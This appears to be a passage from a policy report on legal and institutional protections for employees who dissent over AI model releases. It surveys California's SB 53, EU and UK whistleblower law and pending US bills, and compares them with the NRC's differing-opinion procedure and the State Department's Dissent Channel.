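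California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects all employees, covered or not, who report what they believe is a violation of the law by the company. SB 53 expanded what they can report by creating new legal duties. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that colleagues skipped a test promised in that framework can therefore report a violation of state law.

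As with Anthropic's own reporting channel, disagreement with the danger threshold itself doesn't count. California has in effect given legal force to companies' promises but lets the companies decide what to promise. A company can even raise the threshold, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Where a report must go, and what the company owes in return

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside assessors such as METR, or colleagues in general.

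Her Slack post is a hard case because its readers include people on the list and thousands who are not. She can argue that she told her superiors and that the other readers don't remove her protection. The company can reply that it objected to the broadcast and would have welcomed the same message in private, and the statute doesn't settle the point. One likely defence, that executives already knew the test results, is weak. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even when the recipient already knows the information, and a court might well read SB 53 the same way. She would be much safer if she sent the argument to her manager before posting it.

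She could also use the anonymous process that large developers must provide. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. Anthropic also updates its board quarterly. AIWI found in January 2026 that OpenAI's revised policy promised neither monthly updates nor quarterly reports to directors, but the statutory duty applies whatever the policy says. AIWI also noted that OpenAI did not restrict the channel to particular employees, so the company may regard all of them as covered.

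These duties create a reporting channel with some board supervision, which falls short of a formal dissent procedure. A monthly update could be one sentence saying the company looked into the matter and took no action. Nobody has to answer the engineer's reasoning or delay the launch. If she reports five days before the launch, the first update may come three weeks after it.

The Institute for Law & AI also points out that an employee may use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her belief is honest but poorly supported and the company identifies her, she may have no claim under SB 53 even though she used the channel properly.

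### Proving retaliation

In an ordinary lawsuit, the person who sues must prove the whole case. This is very hard for a dismissed employee, because the evidence of motive is in the employer's messages and its managers' memories. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI as an example and argue that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

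Under SB 53, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her protected report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if she had not made the report.

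Suppose the engineer's report qualifies, and her manager wrote to a colleague that she had "become a distraction since that post". That message would probably meet her part of the burden of proof. The company could still win by producing a staffing plan, dated before the post, that moved her to the new project. If it could only say that it had been thinking about reorganising, it should lose.

This rule covers dismissals that may have had two motives, an issue OpenAI's policy leaves open. If one of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 could show that a protected report contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. But the researcher would first need to have made a protected report, and an internal argument about monitorability would qualify only if it described a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of law.

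The engineer must also show that the transfer harmed her, though California courts have not required a pay cut. In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), an appeal court let a school principal pursue a claim over a sideways move to a smaller, higher-achieving school, because a jury could find that the move set back her career. Being taken off a lab's most important model could set back an engineer's career in a similar way.

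Lawyers disagree about what a whistleblower could win. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law firm's publication, reads the law as allowing only court orders and lawyers' fees, while the Institute for Law & AI and a firm writing for Mondaq include damages. SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention damages, but its remedies add to those in other state laws, which supports the broader reading. Regulators can fine a company up to $1 million for breaching its own framework but only up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is too little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

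The court order may help her more than the money. A judge can temporarily reverse the transfer if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue it, the judge must weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees, which is an unusually direct recognition of harm to colleagues who have not yet spoken.

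### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every private employer with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do, and why. This is closer to a duty to reply than anything in SB 53, but three months is far too long for a dispute about next week's launch.

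The Directive also protects more people, including contractors, shareholders and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation and the employer must justify its actions. In California, she must also show that the report contributed to the harm.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law in the areas it lists. Breaches of the AI Act joined the list on 2 August 2026. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are, roughly, large-scale harms to the public. An engineer in Dublin who thinks her company has not addressed such a risk may therefore have reasonable grounds to believe that it is breaking the law, even if it fully followed its own framework. In California,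 the same complaint might count only as a disagreement about policy.

An employee who objects to a deployment decision in a Slack post to all her colleagues would probably not be protected from retaliation. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who use the internal channel, go to a public authority or, under stricter conditions, make the information public, and a message to all colleagues is none of these. If she filed the same text through the channel and her manager reassigned her afterwards, she would have a much stronger retaliation claim.

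She could also write to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The office opened an online tool for confidential reports in November 2025, and people can use it anonymously. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closest to encouraging a dissent forum. It lists letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but it doesn't set out a procedure.

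The Directive's protections don't apply in Britain, which left the EU before the deadline for putting the Directive into national law. Transformer is wrong to suggest that many of them still do. Google DeepMind's London staff rely instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects a worker who tells her employer something that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a likely danger to any person's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic, so the Act is more useful than SB 53 to a worker who objects to a lawful release, provided she addresses the warning to her employer.

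### Other states and the bills in Congress

New York's general whistleblower law protects employees and contractors who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois has had similar protection for employees since 2025. In either state, the engineer would not need to predict 50 deaths, but "premature" would still be too vague. She should again write to a supervisor. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, so their staff will be able to report breaches of those requirements too.

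No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or security weaknesses, such as flaws that could let a foreign power steal a model. It would also protect those who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

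That last category could protect the engineer even if the release were lawful, as long as she described a specific danger. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, she could report the danger to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. A company-wide post would raise the same doubt as in California.

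In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and supporters will then have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken the state protections. A draft package released in June 2026 would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. A linked bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is uncertain whether this would reach SB 53's whistleblower section, which is part of California's labour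 code and separate from the transparency rules.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections has made a broad override of state laws less likely. Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

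### When employees act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The government based its 2020 complaint against Google on this law. A single employee's post can be protected if she is trying to start group action or voicing a complaint that colleagues share.

In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board held that nursing-home employees who reported excessive heat to a state hotline had no protection because they were acting out of concern for the patients, not over their own working conditions. By that reasoning, the engineer's post about the danger to the public is unprotected. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she wrote that the launch date was forcing her team to work nights and asked colleagues to join her in requesting more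 time. A demand for the right to refuse military work might also be protected, since it concerns what an employer can make its staff do.

The Act does not cover independent contractors, supervisors, or managers who help set company policy. A team leader who uses her own judgement to assign work may count as a supervisor, so the law can exclude the people who know most about a release.

### Trade secrets and securities law

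A post inside the company doesn't normally give away a trade secret, but the engineer may still break an access rule by including results that only a small group may see. The risk is greater if she discloses them outside the company. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to METR or a newspaper, and it may not cover a warning to the attorney general about a danger that is legal. SB 53 bars the company from punishing a covered employee for that warning, but it doesn't expressly rule out a trade-secret suit.

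Securities law adds some protection when a dispute affects investors. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the commission that the company's agreements appeared to require them to get OpenAI's permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, according to Transformer.

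Two federal statutes protect people who report securities violations, but they treat internal reports differently. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers internal reports and applies to public companies such as Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Neither statute protects an engineer for arguing only that a model needs more testing. If she wrote that executives had told investors the model was safe when they knew it had failed its tests, she might be reporting fraud.

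A public company also has a legitimate reason to limit who can read such a post. News that a flagship model is unsafe could move the share price, and an employee who trades on it, or tips off a friend who does, may be guilty of insider trading. This risk grows with the number of readers, so a company could more easily defend a forum limited to staff with relevant knowledge than one open to all employees.

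### Enforcement so far

No retaliation claim under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is about how the company tested its models. It alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which doesn't mention SB 53.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, and has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Section 1102.5 would protect an OpenAI employee in California who responded with evidence of lawbreaking, whatever her job. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, made a similar appeal to AI workers on 17 September and offers a confidential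 portal for complaints.

Some employees may already have reported dangers without the public knowing, because SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports the office has reviewed.

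## The US nuclear regulator's procedure for differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear plants. Its engineers often have to answer questions with incomplete evidence, such as how hard a newly mapped earthquake fault could shake a reactor, and some of them disagree with the agency's answer. An employee who disagrees can have specialists review her objection and get a written decision with reasons, even if nobody has broken a rule. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have no right to a reasoned reply when they think a lawful decision is dangerous.

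### Three ways to disagree

The agency expects staff to start by talking to their supervisor. They can also take any work-related concern to any other manager, a right that the NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015) describes as a complement to the two formal procedures. These conversations have no deadline, and nobody has to keep a record of them.

The first formal procedure is non-concurrence. Much of the NRC's work consists of documents that several people must agree to, or "concur" in, before a manager signs them. An eligible employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur and explain why in writing. Under NRC rules, the purpose is to inform the managers' decision, so they receive the objection while they can still change the document. Objections can also reach the commissioners who head the agency. When NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, they told the commissioners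 in their paper that a colleague had non-concurred over one screening process.

Once the agency has established a position by signing a document, an employee can challenge that position with a differing professional opinion (DPO). The objection may be technical, legal or about policy, as long as it relates to the agency's mission. An employee whose non-concurrence was unsuccessful can raise the same point again as a DPO.

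### From written objection to final answer

The NRC's directive on the DPO procedure (NRC, 2023) is still the fullest account of how the steps fit together, although the agency shortened the deadlines in March 2026.

The dissenter fills in a form describing the agency's position, her objection, its importance for safety, what could happen if the agency does nothing, and an alternative. She can also rank specialists she would like on the review panel. If she wants to keep her identity confidential, a manager can submit the form for her and relay messages, but the programme does not accept fully anonymous submissions.

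The programme's manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement then screen the form. They turn away personnel grievances, allegations of misconduct (which go to the agency's inspector general) and objections the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information. They may also bring the dissenter and the deciding official together to seek a quick settlement.

If that fails, they set up a panel, normally of three people, including one from the dissenter's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office from the one handling the objection. No member should have authority over the dissenter, and as far as possible none should have helped form the position she disputes. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it. This makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker objection than the one she made.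 It then studies the records, interviews people and, if necessary, consults outside experts. It should not consider her qualifications or possible motives.

The panel's report is advisory. The deciding official sends the dissenter a memorandum explaining the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. Any changes the official orders must have completion dates, and the dissenter must be kept informed of progress. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, who runs the agency's staff, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them. The decision on appeal is final.

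| Step | Who acts | Goal in 2023, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager and enforcement director | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | Dissenter, deciding official, programme manager | 10 |
| Choice of panel | Enforcement director, deciding official, dissenter, programme manager | 10 |
| Review and report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Head of an office or region, or a deputy | 30 |
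| Appeal, if filed within 15 days | Executive Director or commissioners | 77 |

All these steps together, including the time to file an appeal, come to 227 business days, or more than ten months.

When a case closes, the agency posts the file on an internal website, with access limits if the material is sensitive. If the dissenter asks, managers also consider publishing it, and she can have her name removed. The agency keeps the file for 30 years. If the dispute concerns a document going to the commissioners, who head the agency, staff must enclose the file so that they see the objection with the recommendation.

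The procedure has two important weaknesses. First, the deciding official normally heads the office or region that produced the disputed document, and so has a reason to defend it. The panel and the appeal only partly correct for this. Second, a DPO does not suspend the position it challenges. Managers should act quickly on a submission that suggests an immediate danger to the public, but otherwise the agency keeps acting on that position, and the dissenter must do her assigned work even if it implements the decision she opposes.

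An employee can prepare a differing professional opinion during paid working hours, and managers may not mark her down for it in appraisals. If she suffers reprisal, she can go to the inspector general or to the US Office of Special Counsel, which is outside the agency. The 2023 directive also lists the union grievance procedure, but staff may have lost that option. In August 2025, the NRC removed references to its union agreement from its rules for writing directives, citing an executive order on excluding agencies from federal labour-relations programmes (NRC, 2025).

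### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon plant

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a plant operated by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) on the California coast. In 2008 researchers discovered the Shoreline fault nearby. In 2011 PG&E sent the NRC a new study of the local geology, which concluded that three faults could each shake the ground significantly harder than the earthquake assumed in the plant's design.

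In his submission, *Diablo Canyon Seismic DPO*, Peck argued that the NRC's response broke its own requirements and the plant's licence. He believed the reactors were running outside their licensed limits and that PG&E needed a licence amendment to continue. He was concerned that operating outside the design limits reduces the margin of safety, though a summary of his argument in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* acknowledges that he had noted no immediate or significant safety issue.

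Peck (2014) recalled in *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon* that he began using the two formal procedures in 2012. He filed the DPO on 19 July 2013, according to the local newspaper New Times, and the review panel ruled against him. He appealed, and New Times' *Solid Ground* reports that the agency published its answer on 10 September 2014, within an hour of an announcement by PG&E. Both the NRC and PG&E concluded that the plant could withstand the Shoreline fault. The Santa Barbara Independent quotes the NRC as saying there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new seismic information.

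The DPO and appeal took nearly fourteen months, longer than even the 2023 goals would allow. The environmental group Friends of the Earth obtained Peck's submission and posted it publicly before the agency finished.

It is unclear whether the agency was wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* argues that there is little doubt Peck was right. The group, a longstanding critic of the NRC, obtained internal emails and memos about a licence amendment that PG&E had requested in October 2011. They indicate that the NRC's reviewers found the request unacceptable and planned to reject it. This is good evidence that other staff doubted PG&E's approach, but they could have rejected the request without agreeing with Peck that the plant was already outside its licence. Peck himself wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations, although the headline of his article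 said it had reached the wrong answer.

The plant kept running, and in 2022 a California law extended its operation through 2030. The law also required a new seismic assessment, which PG&E issued in March 2024. According to *Independent Peer Review Panel Response To PG&E's 2024 Updated Seismic Assessment* (Seitz, Dawson and Johnson, 2026), a state review panel found that parts of the assessment needed more explanation and documentation. The panel was still responding to PG&E's comments in February 2026, so specialists were still debating the site's earthquake risk more than a decade after the regulator rejected Peck's dissent.

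Peck had left the plant by the time the NRC answered his appeal and was working for the agency as a senior reactor technical instructor. The job title alone doesn't show whether the move was routine, a promotion or a punishment.

Panels do sometimes side with the dissenter. In 2018 one examined an objection to how the NRC had handled an illegal shipment from another plant, the Columbia Generating Station. The panel answered each of the dissenter's points separately. On one, it found the objection substantiated, writing in NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the plant operator's review of how far the problem extended. The panel was criticizing its own agency's reasoning, which a panel of the deciding official's subordinates might have been reluctant to do.

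### How many people use it, and what they fear

Mike King, the agency's Executive Director for Operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that staff use the two formal procedures about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. Informal discussion may settle nearly all other disagreements. But fear of filing would also keep the number low, and the agency has evidence that some staff are afraid to file.

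After staff surveys in 2015 raised concerns, the NRC's Office of Enforcement studied reprisal inside the agency. The study, released with redactions in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that a perception of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data do not conclusively show that reprisal is pervasive. It treats perception as just as important as reality, because an employee who wrongly believes that a filing lowered her appraisal may still tell her colleagues so, and they may act on it.

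Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reads the same evidence more harshly. David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had requested the study, and he lists these results from the 2015 survey:

- 64% of employees believed they could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.
- 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.
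- 77% said it was safe to speak up at the NRC.
- 20% had heard of someone in the past year who had met a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

These percentages measure opinion fairly reliably, since nearly 80% of the workforce typically responded to the agency-wide surveys. They are a weaker measure of how often managers punish anyone, because a fifth of the staff could have heard about the same two or three people. The study also drew on inquiries to several offices and the staff union about known cases, and found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years.

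People who have used the DPO procedure know it best, but there are too few of them for a useful survey. The NRC redacted their answers to protect their anonymity. Lochbaum obtained the redacted page from a confidential source and calculated from its percentages that about nine people had answered in 2013. Every 2016 result was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent that year. All of the 2016 respondents reported a negative consequence from filing, and Lochbaum adds that more than one filer had privately told him the same.

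He concludes that the NRC has a "chilled work environment" by its own definition, which requires only that the perception of reprisal extend beyond isolated individuals. He is right about the definition, but most large organisations would probably meet it. His stronger point is that the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers were afraid to speak up than at the NRC itself.

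The fear extends beyond nuclear regulation. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed dissent channels at six federal agencies and reported that many employees considered them a waste of time and feared retaliation (POGO, 2020). Evidently, a good written procedure alone doesn't remove the fear.

### Faster answers since 2026

Delay has been the other common complaint. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on schedules proportionate to the safety significance of the objection. In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture with former commissioners, managers and staff. One of the workshop's four sessions covered improving the DPO and concurrence processes and interactions with the agency's lawyers. An executive order on reforming the NRC added pressure for speed.

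In March 2026 the agency cut its target for a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which had historically taken 59 days, should now take between 11 and 15. According to Nuclear News, the agency expects to save this time through three changes. Staff who review a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. They will first check whether the agency has already answered the same objection. A new screening tool will rank each objection by its importance for safety, so that minor ones get less effort.

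Freeing reviewers from other work is an obvious improvement because it can shorten the wait without shortening the review. The screening tool is riskier because whoever applies it must judge how important an issue is before anyone has reviewed the evidence, and dissenters and managers often disagree about that importance. Peck's objection might well have ranked low because it identified no immediate danger.

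King says the changes will not make reviews less thorough, but the evidence so far is about speed. The agency tried the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days. It had not reported a trial on a DPO, which needs a panel.

The agency may also find it harder to staff those panels. At a budget hearing in 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. A panel needs people who know the subject but did not help form the disputed position, and such people become scarce when specialists leave. Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026) reports that the agency is also reorganising around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, with changes due to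 start that summer. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release that the purpose was "more efficient and timely decision making". Managers under pressure to decide faster have more reason to treat an objection as a delay, much as executives at an AI company do before a launch.

### What an AI developer could copy

The panel would work well at an AI company. A company with several teams testing its models could find three people who understand cyberattack evaluations but did not run the disputed ones. It could let the dissenter choose one of them, have her agree to a summary of the issues, and require a named executive to answer with reasons. The workload would probably be modest. The NRC, whose budget figures suggest a workforce of roughly 2,800, handles about ten cases a year, though a company that releases models every few weeks might see more. The company should not copy the NRC's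 rule that the head of the originating office decides, because that could put the product team in charge of objections to its own launch.

The regulator's timetable would be too slow for an AI company. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so an answer after fourteen months can still change how it operates, but an AI company may have replaced the disputed model by then. Even the new target of 11 to 21 business days, or two to four weeks, is too long for the engineer who finds a gap in the cyber tests and has five days.

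Non-concurrence suits her better, because it needs no panel before the decision. At OpenAI, for example, she could refuse to concur in the report on the model's test results, and her reasons would go with the report to the Safety Advisory Group and the executive who decides. The company would have to choose carefully whose agreement it asks for. The testers who thought GPT-4o was off could have used such a rule only if OpenAI had asked them to concur.

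A DPO would be more useful for challenging decisions that apply to more than one launch, such as where the company sets its danger thresholds or how it rewrites its safety framework. A panel could spend three weeks on a threshold and still report in time to affect the next several models. The company would also need a substitute for the NRC's inspector general and the Office of Special Counsel, since its employees have no equivalent bodies to investigate a claim that they lost their jobs for filing an objection.

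## The US State Department's Dissent Channel

Diplomats can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to tell the Secretary of State that a policy is wrong, and the department must reply. The disagreements are larger than most of those under the NRC's procedure, which are technical and concern the work of one office. Often they are about a policy the president has chosen personally. The channel is therefore a test of whether promised protections hold when dissenters oppose something the people in charge badly want to do.

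### From Vietnam to a formal channel

The channel came out of the Vietnam War, which many younger diplomats opposed. Sara Berndt, a department historian, and Holly Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, tell its history in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In 1967 the department officially recognised the Open Forum, a volunteer association of younger officers who brought alternative views into policy debates. Three years later, a reform programme recommended that officers be free to submit dissenting statements.

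Also in 1970, about 50 officers signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Richard Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers. They kept their jobs but came under intense pressure to stay quiet.

In February 1971 the department told officers that they could dissent "without fear of pressure or penalty". That November it issued instructions stressing that dissent should stay inside the department, at least at first. The chair of the Open Forum, a staff association, objected that the instructions did not require anyone to act on a dissent, and asked for an office that would circulate the messages and answer them. The department agreed in April 1972 and gave the task to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's strategists. The duty to reply, the most useful part of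 the procedure for a dissenter, exists because the Open Forum insisted on it.

The department's leaders may have had other motives. The New York Times suggested in November 1971 that they wanted to curb leaks, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration promoted the channel to improve its reputation.

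### Who may write and who must answer

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, sets out the channel's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) describes the same deadlines and division of work nearly twenty years later.

Only US citizens who work for the department or for USAID, the foreign aid agency, may use the Dissent Channel. This excludes contractors, retired staff and most of the people embassies hire locally. Messages must concern a substantive question of foreign policy. The channel does not take personnel complaints, and reports of lawbreaking or waste go to the department's inspector general. Anthropic's channel, by contrast, is for reporting breaches rather than disagreeing with policy.

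Diplomats should try ordinary discussion before using the Dissent Channel, and the Policy Planning Staff may reject a message that doesn't meet the criteria. But nobody has to approve the text. An ambassador who receives a dissent message must send it on promptly, even if it criticizes the ambassador's own advice. The Policy Planning Staff immediately gives copies to the Secretary, three other senior officials and the chair of the Open Forum. OpenAI's employees have no similarly direct way to send dissent to the company's most senior leaders.

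The director of Policy Planning must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The Open Forum's chair checks the reply before it goes out, but this is a modest safeguard, and the people who write the reply advise the Secretary whose policy the dissenter disputes. The rules don't provide for an independent panel like the NRC's, an appeal, or a pause in the policy while the dissenter waits.

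Dissenters give their names, but the department must not reveal their identities or the contents of their messages beyond a small group. Managers must not hold a dissent against its writer in a performance report. The inspector general investigates complaints of reprisal or improper disclosure. Offenders risk penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal or, rarely, prosecution.

### How often diplomats use it

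Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files. Messages averaged almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. The NRC handles about as many formal dissents with a far smaller staff than the State Department, which had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017. But a single message can carry hundreds of signatures, so the number of messages understates how many people take part.

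The replies to two early dissents would have met the later deadline. *Some Adjustment of U.S. Policy in the South Asian Crisis*, a dissent from New Delhi, is dated 15 December 1971, and the reply is dated 10 January 1972. A March 1973 message about arms sales to Pakistan received a reply in under eight weeks. But the war between India and Pakistan ended the day after the New Delhi dissent, so the reply came too late to affect policy during the fighting.

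Sources disagree about whether the messages change policy. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the few public examples that they may rarely do so. Its one apparent exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement. Berndt and Holzer say messages do have an impact, for example by prompting a policy review or delaying a decision. They have seen far more of the evidence, but they have an interest in defending the channel. The public examples are probably unrepresentative, because diplomats are more likely to leak a message about a major presidential policy than one that led to a visa rule being corrected.

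### The Blood telegram of 1971

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, after a party seeking autonomy for the region won a national election. On 6 April, Americans at the consulate in Dacca (now Dhaka) sent a telegram protesting their government's failure to denounce atrocities. They wrote that the term genocide applied. The State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State* lists 20 signers, although Berndt and Holzer give the number as seven.

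Archer Blood, who headed the consulate, thought it inappropriate to sign the telegram while he held that position. But he authorised it, added that he shared its views, and predicted that East Pakistan would probably win independence, which it did that December. Nine specialists in Washington endorsed the telegram the same day. Joseph Farland, the ambassador to Pakistan, defended the staff's right to express their views.

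The department replied within a day but largely avoided the main objection. Joseph Sisco, a senior official, drafted the answer and Secretary of State Rogers approved it. Sisco pointed to conflicting reports about atrocities and listed the department's public statements on the conflict, none of which addressed the atrocities that the consulate had reported.

Policy did not change. Nixon valued his friendship with Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, and documents published by the National Security Archive show that the US opening to China, which Pakistan was secretly helping to arrange, also influenced his support for Pakistan. The staff in Dacca could not argue against this reason because they did not know about it. An Anthropic employee who sees only the redacted risk report could be in the same position.

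The administration then pressed Rogers to move Blood back to Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Blood left Dacca within months. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), which represents diplomats, gave him an award for dissent that year. He later became the second-ranking official at the embassy in New Delhi, but he never became an ambassador. Many able diplomats never do, so his later career doesn't prove that he suffered lasting punishment. The recall is much stronger evidence that he was punished, and it came only months after the department had promised that dissenters would face no penalty.

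At the time, that promise was a single sentence that no one was assigned to enforce. Later rules fixed part of the problem by involving the inspector general, but they did not protect against pressure from the White House, which Blood faced, because an inspector general can recommend discipline for an ambassador but not for a president. A company's policy has the same weakness if the people enforcing it report to a chief executive who wants a dissenter gone.

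Such cases continued after the department created the formal channel. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's office for Cyprus, used the channel to oppose Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's policy there. Within days he lost that position, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation. He later became an ambassador. Diplomats routinely change jobs every few years, which makes a punitive transfer easy to disguise.

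### Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

In 2016, 51 diplomats asked for American military strikes against the Syrian government to push it towards a negotiated peace. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but President Barack Obama did not adopt their proposal. No punishment of the diplomats appears to have become public.

A much larger dissent message, in January 2017, opposed President Donald Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Staff circulated the draft electronically, and nearly 1,000 people reportedly signed it. *Stifling Dissent* (2020) cites a New York Times report that the White House responded by saying officials who disagreed should quit. This threat stopped short of dismissal, but the department's rules forbid anyone to discourage use of the channel. The administration revised the ban in March, after courts had blocked it, and the Congressional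 Research Service found no sign that the dissent had changed the policy.

On 13 July 2021, diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up evacuations. The Taliban took the city on 15 August. The department's normal deadline for a reply was thirty working days, which gave it until 24 August, nine days after the city fell. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told the Senate that year that he factored what he read in the channel into his thinking and actions. The evacuation began before the collapse, but it is hard to separate the effect of the message from that of other warnings.

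The engineer with five days before a launch would benefit more from the immediate delivery to the Secretary than from the reply, because the decision-maker could read her objection before acting.

### Whether the messages should stay secret

The House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed the Kabul diplomats' message in 2023 to learn what they had predicted. Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would write less candidly if they expected members of Congress to read their messages. After the committee's chairman threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress, the department let members read the message with the signers' names removed.

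There are reasons for secrecy besides protecting dissenters' names. Berndt and Holzer argue that a leak can turn an apolitical policy tool into a weapon against either the dissenters or senior officials. A Secretary who expects a message to be published may also answer it more cautiously, and a dissenter writing for the press has less reason to concede the weak points in an argument.

But secrecy also makes it easy for the department to file a dissent away and forget it. Outsiders can see that the reply to Dacca avoided the subject of the atrocities, but only because the government eventually published the documents. The department's retired files remain classified, and the messages it released in 2018 were all at least 35 years old when Berndt and Holzer wrote. Congress needs to learn much sooner than that whether officials ignored a warning before a disaster.

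The fear that disclosure will silence people has some basis, though the evidence is mixed. The travel-ban message leaked in 2017, yet hundreds of employees signed another dissent eight years later. But people may feel safer in a large group, and a lone analyst with an unpopular view has more to lose, even with her name removed.

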